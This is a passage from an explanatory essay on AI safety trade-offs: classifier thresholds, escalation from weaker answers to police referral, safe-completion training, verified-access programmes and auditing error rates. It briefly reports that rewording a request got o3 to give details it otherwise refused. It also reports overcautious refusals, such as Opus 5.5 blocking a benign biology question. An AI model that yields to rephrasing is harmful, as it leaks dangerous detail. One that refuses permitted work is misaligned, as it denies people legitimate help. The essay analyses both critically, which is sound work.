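A classifier's score can't be used as *p* without adjustment. Suppose a company trains a classifier on equal numbers of malicious and innocent examples, and the classifier gives a user a score of 0.9. Even if the score is accurate for that mixture, it corresponds to a likelihood ratio of only 9. If one user in 100,000 is malicious, this user's chance of being malicious is about 0.009%, which is just too low to justify withholding even the one detail.

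These results all depend on invented costs. If the missing detail sets a researcher back a day, *C* might be 100, and the threshold rises to 1%. It also rises to about 1% if most attackers could find the detail elsewhere, so that withholding it is worth only 100 units. The previous section's figures gave a referral threshold of between one in 20,000 and one in 400, because they valued a prevented mass shooting at 400 to 20,000 times the cost of a needless referral. The 9% threshold here is much higher because the ratio is only ten. Nobody has measured these costs well, so a company should try several plausible values and be wary of any policy that only one of them supports.

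Using the same *B* for both responses is also a simplification. Withholding a detail leaves an attacker free, while a police visit may lead to an arrest. If withholding the detail already achieves 2,000 of the 10,000 units, a referral adds only the other 8,000, and the threshold for making one rises to 11%.

### From a shorter answer to a police report

| Response | What an innocent user loses | Evidence that could justify it |
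|---|---|---|
| Less detailed answer | Some detail | The topic and the detail requested |
| Question about context | A little time and privacy | A request whose best answer depends on the purpose |
| Refusal | The whole answer | Content too dangerous for any unverified user, or a stated wish to do harm |
| Human review | Privacy | Several separate warning signs, or one very serious one |
| Suspension | The account, and perhaps work that depends on it | A reviewer's finding of a serious or repeated breach |
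| Referral | Possibly a police visit or an arrest | Signs of a real plan, such as a named victim and a weapon |

Some users would rank these differently. A novelist might rather be refused than have a stranger read the draft, and a nurse in a hurry might prefer the reverse.

A weaker model can also supply the less detailed answer, as Opus 5 does when Fable 5's biology classifier is triggered. Anthropic says an alternative was to delay Fable 5's release for weeks or months while it refined the classifier, which would also have kept the model from people with no interest in biology.

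A chatbot can ask for context, but a user can easily lie in reply or have another chatbot write the lie. Asking works best when the reply changes which answer is useful without leading the chatbot to reveal anything dangerous. For example, a parent whose child has swallowed something needs first aid, while a crime novelist needs to know how a detective would notice the poison. A poisoner who pretended to be either of them would learn little about poisoning.

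Companies have started to add steps between refusal and suspension. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI said in October 2026 that ChatGPT would answer more cautiously when a user's recent chats showed warning signs of violence. It could also end a chat automatically if the user seemed fixated on violence, and OpenAI might pause the account if this happened several times. A pause is easier to undo than a ban. But OpenAI didn't define the warning signs, and people who write about violent thoughts to get help may look fixated too.

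A ban needs stronger evidence because it can affect more than one account. OpenAI says it may also ban a user's other accounts and try to stop the user from opening new ones.

Users should normally be able to tell when a company has weakened a chatbot's answer. Anthropic at first hid some of Fable 5's safeguards, which concerned the development of advanced AI models. After researchers complained, it made them visible and apologised for "the wrong tradeoff", according to Fortune (2026). Someone who doesn't know that an answer is incomplete may rely on it, and can't complain if the company weakened it by mistake. Visible safeguards help attackers learn which attempts failed. A company can reasonably accept that when a weakened answer does little harm to innocent people, but it may have to keep a police referral secret for a while.

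### Judging the answer instead of the person

A chatbot can avoid some guesses about a user's intent by judging how dangerous an answer would be in the wrong hands, whoever asked for it. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to do this.

In one example, two prompts ask for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic mixture from a distance. OpenAI's earlier model o3 answered the one that read like an engineering exercise and refused the one phrased slightly more suspiciously. OpenAI had trained o3 to decide whether a request was acceptable, so rewording the request was enough to get the information.

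The new training has two stages. In the first, the model learns from examples of three kinds of reply:

- a full answer, if the request is harmless
- general guidance without operational detail, if the topic is restricted
- a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives, if even a partial answer would be unsafe.

In the second stage, the model writes its own replies, and other models score each one from 0 to 1 for safety (*s*) and for helpfulness (*h*). The reward is the product:

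$$r = h \times s$$

For example, full instructions for a weapon might score 1 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, giving a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 1 for safety but 0.1 for helpfulness, giving a reward of 0.1. A general explanation that points a professional to the relevant safety standards might get a reward of 0.6. Useful alternatives count towards helpfulness, so the model can get a good reward without giving the user exactly what they asked for.

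To isolate the effect of the training, Yuan and colleagues built two smaller models that differed only in this respect. They also compared o3 with GPT-5, which differ in many other ways. Human reviewers judged replies to 2,000 real prompts about illicit behaviour without seeing OpenAI's rules:

| | Trained to refuse | Trained on safe completions |
|---|---|---|
| Matched models: replies judged safe | 87% | 90% |
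| Matched models: reply judged more helpful | 30% | 53% |
| o3 and GPT-5: replies judged safe | 85% | 90% |
| o3 and GPT-5: reply judged more helpful | 32% | 56% |

The training made replies much more helpful with no apparent loss of safety. In a larger test, an AI model graded replies to about 9,000 prompts. The matched models differed most in safety on ambiguous requests, where the model with the new training was safer. It was slightly less safe on openly malicious requests about illicit behaviour, though Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were probably minor.

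The unsafe replies also became less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, the grader rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe replies as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. Some of that improvement may come from other changes to GPT-5. The matched models were about equally safe on these prompts, and helpfulness rose by roughly half a point on a four-point scale.

OpenAI ran these tests on its own models, and an AI did most of the grading. But the human reviewers broadly agreed with its grades, and the matched pair makes this better evidence than most comparisons of safety training.

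The method still takes intent into account. If a user says they want to blow up a building, the model should refuse even general information that it would give to anyone else. An attacker can avoid this refusal by not mentioning the plan, but then gets only the general answer that everybody gets. If the training has worked, falsely claiming to be a researcher should not get them anything more.

A company also has to decide how much detail is dangerous. OpenAI's test is whether the reply would "materially lower the barrier" to harm. Experts will disagree about which replies do, but they can at least read the reply, while they can't observe the user's intent directly. Judging each reply works less well when a user splits a harmful task across several requests, so a company still needs to monitor whole conversations.

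*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a shift in research from bare refusals towards explanations and safer alternatives. Its method is designed to make refusals more useful without changing which requests are refused.

### The same limits for everyone

In October 2026 OpenAI applied similar reasoning to a whole topic, past mass attacks. According to Constantin, ChatGPT will give less detail about these attacks and the attackers, even if the information is available elsewhere online. It won't reconstruct how an attack was carried out, including which weapons the attacker used and how they got them, or compare in detail how much harm different attacks did. These limits apply "regardless of a user's age or reason for asking". Users can still ask how attacks affected victims and communities, and how to recognise warning signs.

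One objection to withholding this material is that historians, journalists and people who plan school security need some of it, and they far outnumber would-be attackers. OpenAI is also withholding facts that anyone can find in a newspaper archive or an official inquiry, so its refusal may not stop anybody.

One reply is that easy access elsewhere also means the limit hinders researchers less, since they can use the archive. A chatbot mainly saves people the work of collecting and comparing the facts, which a historian will usually do anyway but a teenager drifting towards violence may not. The limit also doesn't require the chatbot to judge the user, so nobody has to persuade it that they are a historian, and it treats no one as a suspect for asking.

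This seems a reasonable policy for reconstructions of attacks, but it depends on a guess about how much attackers benefit from having the material collected for them. OpenAI's announcement gives no figures to test that guess. The argument is also much weaker for subjects like virology, because the model may offer help that users can't get anywhere else, and a biologist who is refused it would lose much more than a morning of archive research.

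ChatGPT will withhold practical information about weapons and security systems from users OpenAI believes are under 18, even if they show no sign of violent intent. OpenAI estimates age partly from behaviour, so some adults will get the stricter version by mistake. They can prove their age through an outside company, but they give up some privacy by doing so.

### Access for people who can prove what they do

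Many professionals need detailed answers, and AI companies increasingly let them prove who they are, much as chemical and DNA suppliers check some of their buyers. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes OpenAI as relying less on restricting what its models do and more on verifying who uses their most sensitive abilities.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has the most detailed public rules, with three tiers. OpenAI's equivalent offers automated identity checks for individuals and a model that refuses legitimate security work less often, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. OpenAI covers its main models in *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* and a specialised model in *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*.

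| Programme | Who can apply | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Individuals and organisations on paid plans | Identity or business verification, a description of the work, basic account security |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Also evidence of real security testing, such as an accreditation or a redacted test report, and staff background checks |
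| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Also authority to test critical systems, and a review in collaboration with the US government |
| OpenAI: Trusted Access for Cyber | Individuals and security teams | Identity verification |
| OpenAI: Trusted Access for Biology Research | Organisations | Verifiable affiliation, a purpose that fits the institution's mission, controls against misuse by staff |
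| OpenAI: GPT-Rosalind | Business customers, and academic labs at US universities | Approval of the organisation or lab |

Anthropic also has a Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology safeguards.

The main argument for such programmes is that chatbots wrongly block specialists. In August, Anthropic said that Fable 5 still wasn't usable for professional biology or drug development, because it passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher describes asking several models how a laboratory method removes human cells from patient samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, but the older Opus 5 and four leading open-weight models answered. The molecular biologist who wrote the question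 gave 75% to Opus 5's answer and 85% to answers from two of the open models, one of which cost five cents.

That was one question and one grader, too few to tell how often Opus 5.5 blocks biologists. But it does show how a false alarm can move an honest user to a model that nobody monitors. Refusing here also did little to keep the information from anyone else.

Verification can be quick. A security newsletter, AppSec Santa (2026), describes a researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved within three hours. The newsletter suggests that published work tied to an organisation helps an application. Anthropic now aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and Red Team Access in two weeks, though heavy demand has slowed Red Team decisions. Anthropic warns that approved users may still have allowed work blocked by mistake.

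Some attackers will pass verification, and many honest people won't attempt it. Suppose 200,000 honest people and 20 attackers ask a chatbot about hacking, and verification approves 60% of the honest people and one of the attackers.

| | Honest people | Attackers | Share who are attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before verification | 200,000 | 20 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Verified | 120,000 | 1 | 1 in 120,000 |
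| Not verified | 80,000 | 19 | About 1 in 4,200 |

The company can relax its safeguards for the verified group. But the other 80,000 honest people, who have done nothing wrong, are now in a group where attackers are more than twice as common as before. If the company tightens its safeguards for that group, those people will face more restrictions because others were verified. The one verified attacker may also do more damage than the other 19, because that person now has a more capable or less restricted tool.

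Checking credentials can't rule out bad intentions. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that it had blocked users whose work might support biological weapons. *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* (McPhillips, 2026) reports that the company found about 35 potentially concerning research efforts in 30 days of activity. The people in its case studies were working scientists, many of whom might have passed a check of their profession, and Anthropic said it couldn't be certain whether they intended harm.

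Some users had hidden their locations. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes one who connected through virtual infrastructure in the United States. Other requests came through a platform that served many life scientists, including virologists with ties to military institutions. When one approved customer passes on requests from many people, the company learns little about who is asking by checking that customer.

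Anthropic's cyber programme requires customers to get separate approval before using their access on clients' behalf, and doesn't yet allow them to offer a product that lets clients prompt the model. To limit the damage from stolen API keys, customers must replace their keys at least every seven days, and the lowest tier will stop allowing API keys on December 15, 2026. OpenAI's biology programme requires customers to report suspected misuse within 24 hours. It also treats false information on the application as a breach of contract, which should deter a company with a reputation to lose more than it deters a spy.

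Strict checks also exclude people for reasons unrelated to their intentions. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists possible reasons for denying access, including an applicant's legal environment, difficulty confirming their identity, and having mainly military, intelligence or police customers. Each may affect the risk of misuse, but a careful researcher can't change their country's laws, and an independent one can't apply to Anthropic's two higher tiers or to OpenAI's biology programme at all. Companies could reduce this unfairness by accepting a reference from a known laboratory, or by letting unaffiliated researchers work under the supervision of an approved one.

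### Finding out how often the system is wrong

A company needs to know its error rates to set sensible thresholds, and outsiders need some of the same figures to judge whether it is being careful. OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed only part of what is needed.

| Method | What it can measure | What companies have disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Random audits of unflagged traffic | Forbidden content that the system missed | No results |
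| Labelled samples of flags | The share of flags that were right under the rules | OpenAI's staff review flags, but it gives no share |
| Outcomes returned to reviewers | Whether a suspicion led to evidence of a plan | No sign of a regular system |
| Error rates by user group | Who bears the false alarms | Google has published rates by type of prompt, but not by type of user |
| Appeals | Some of the wrongful decisions | OpenAI allows appeals against bans and Anthropic reviews disputed blocks, but neither gives success rates |
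| Counts at each stage | How much each step filters out | Anthropic has published some classifier rates, and OpenAI a rough number of referrals |

Random audits can find forbidden content that the classifier missed if the sample is large enough. If one unflagged exchange in 10,000 contains such content, reviewers must read about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Oversampling exchanges that scored just below the classifier's threshold can reduce that number. For example, if half the missed content is in the 1% of unflagged exchanges with the highest scores, reading 600 of those would give the same chance. The company also has to sample the rest, or it will never find content disguised well enough to get a low score.

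These audits can't measure missed attackers, who are too rare and may have typed nothing unusual. Testers can partly make up for this by playing the role themselves. For Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published in October 2026, testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and received no parental alerts. If ChatGPT caught a quarter of such cases, and each account were an independent test, the chance of seeing no alerts would be less than 3%. New accounts may not behave like those of real teenagers with a long history, and the test doesn't show how often parents get needless alerts.

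Reviewers who label a sample of flagged exchanges should also see some unflagged ones, without knowing which are which, because otherwise they may assume that everything they see is suspicious. They should record separately whether each exchange broke a rule and whether it contained evidence of harmful intent, with "can't tell" as an allowed answer. A sample of 1,000 flags is enough to estimate the share that broke a rule to within about three percentage points, but no sample is large enough to estimate the share with harmful intent that precisely if reviewers usually answer "can't tell".

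Reviewers could learn more about intent if the police told them what became of their reports. Banks seldom hear back, and an AI company could avoid some of this problem by asking only a few questions, such as whether officers found a weapon or a plan and whether the report told them anything new. The company should record a case with no reply as unknown, because counting it as a false alarm or a success would distort the results.

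A company can use verified users to measure errors by group. Nearly all of them are presumably honest, so the share of their requests that the ordinary classifiers would block is close to the false-positive rate for their profession. The company could run those classifiers on verified toxicologists' requests without acting on the results, then compare the share flagged with the rate for everyone else. It would still know little about students and independent researchers, who may ask different questions. It would also need permission to analyse the data.

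Security professionals who think Claude has wrongly blocked them can send the details to Anthropic. In a letter to an applicant in September, Anthropic (2026) said staff would review the block and use the feedback to refine its safeguards. Such complaints reveal mistakes but don't show how common mistakes are. Suppose a company bans 1,000 users, 100 appeal and 60 win. If the company decides every appeal correctly, at least 6% of the bans were wrong. The true share could be as high as 96%, because nobody has re-examined the other 900 bans. The company could narrow that range by having independent reviewers check a random sample of those 900.

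OpenAI's first Community Safety Report could include some of the missing counts. Rijo notes that OpenAI has promised anonymised examples and "relevant data", but not the number of chats that ChatGPT ends automatically. With that number and a guess at how many users are planning violence, a reader could calculate the maximum share of the ended chats that involve a real plan.
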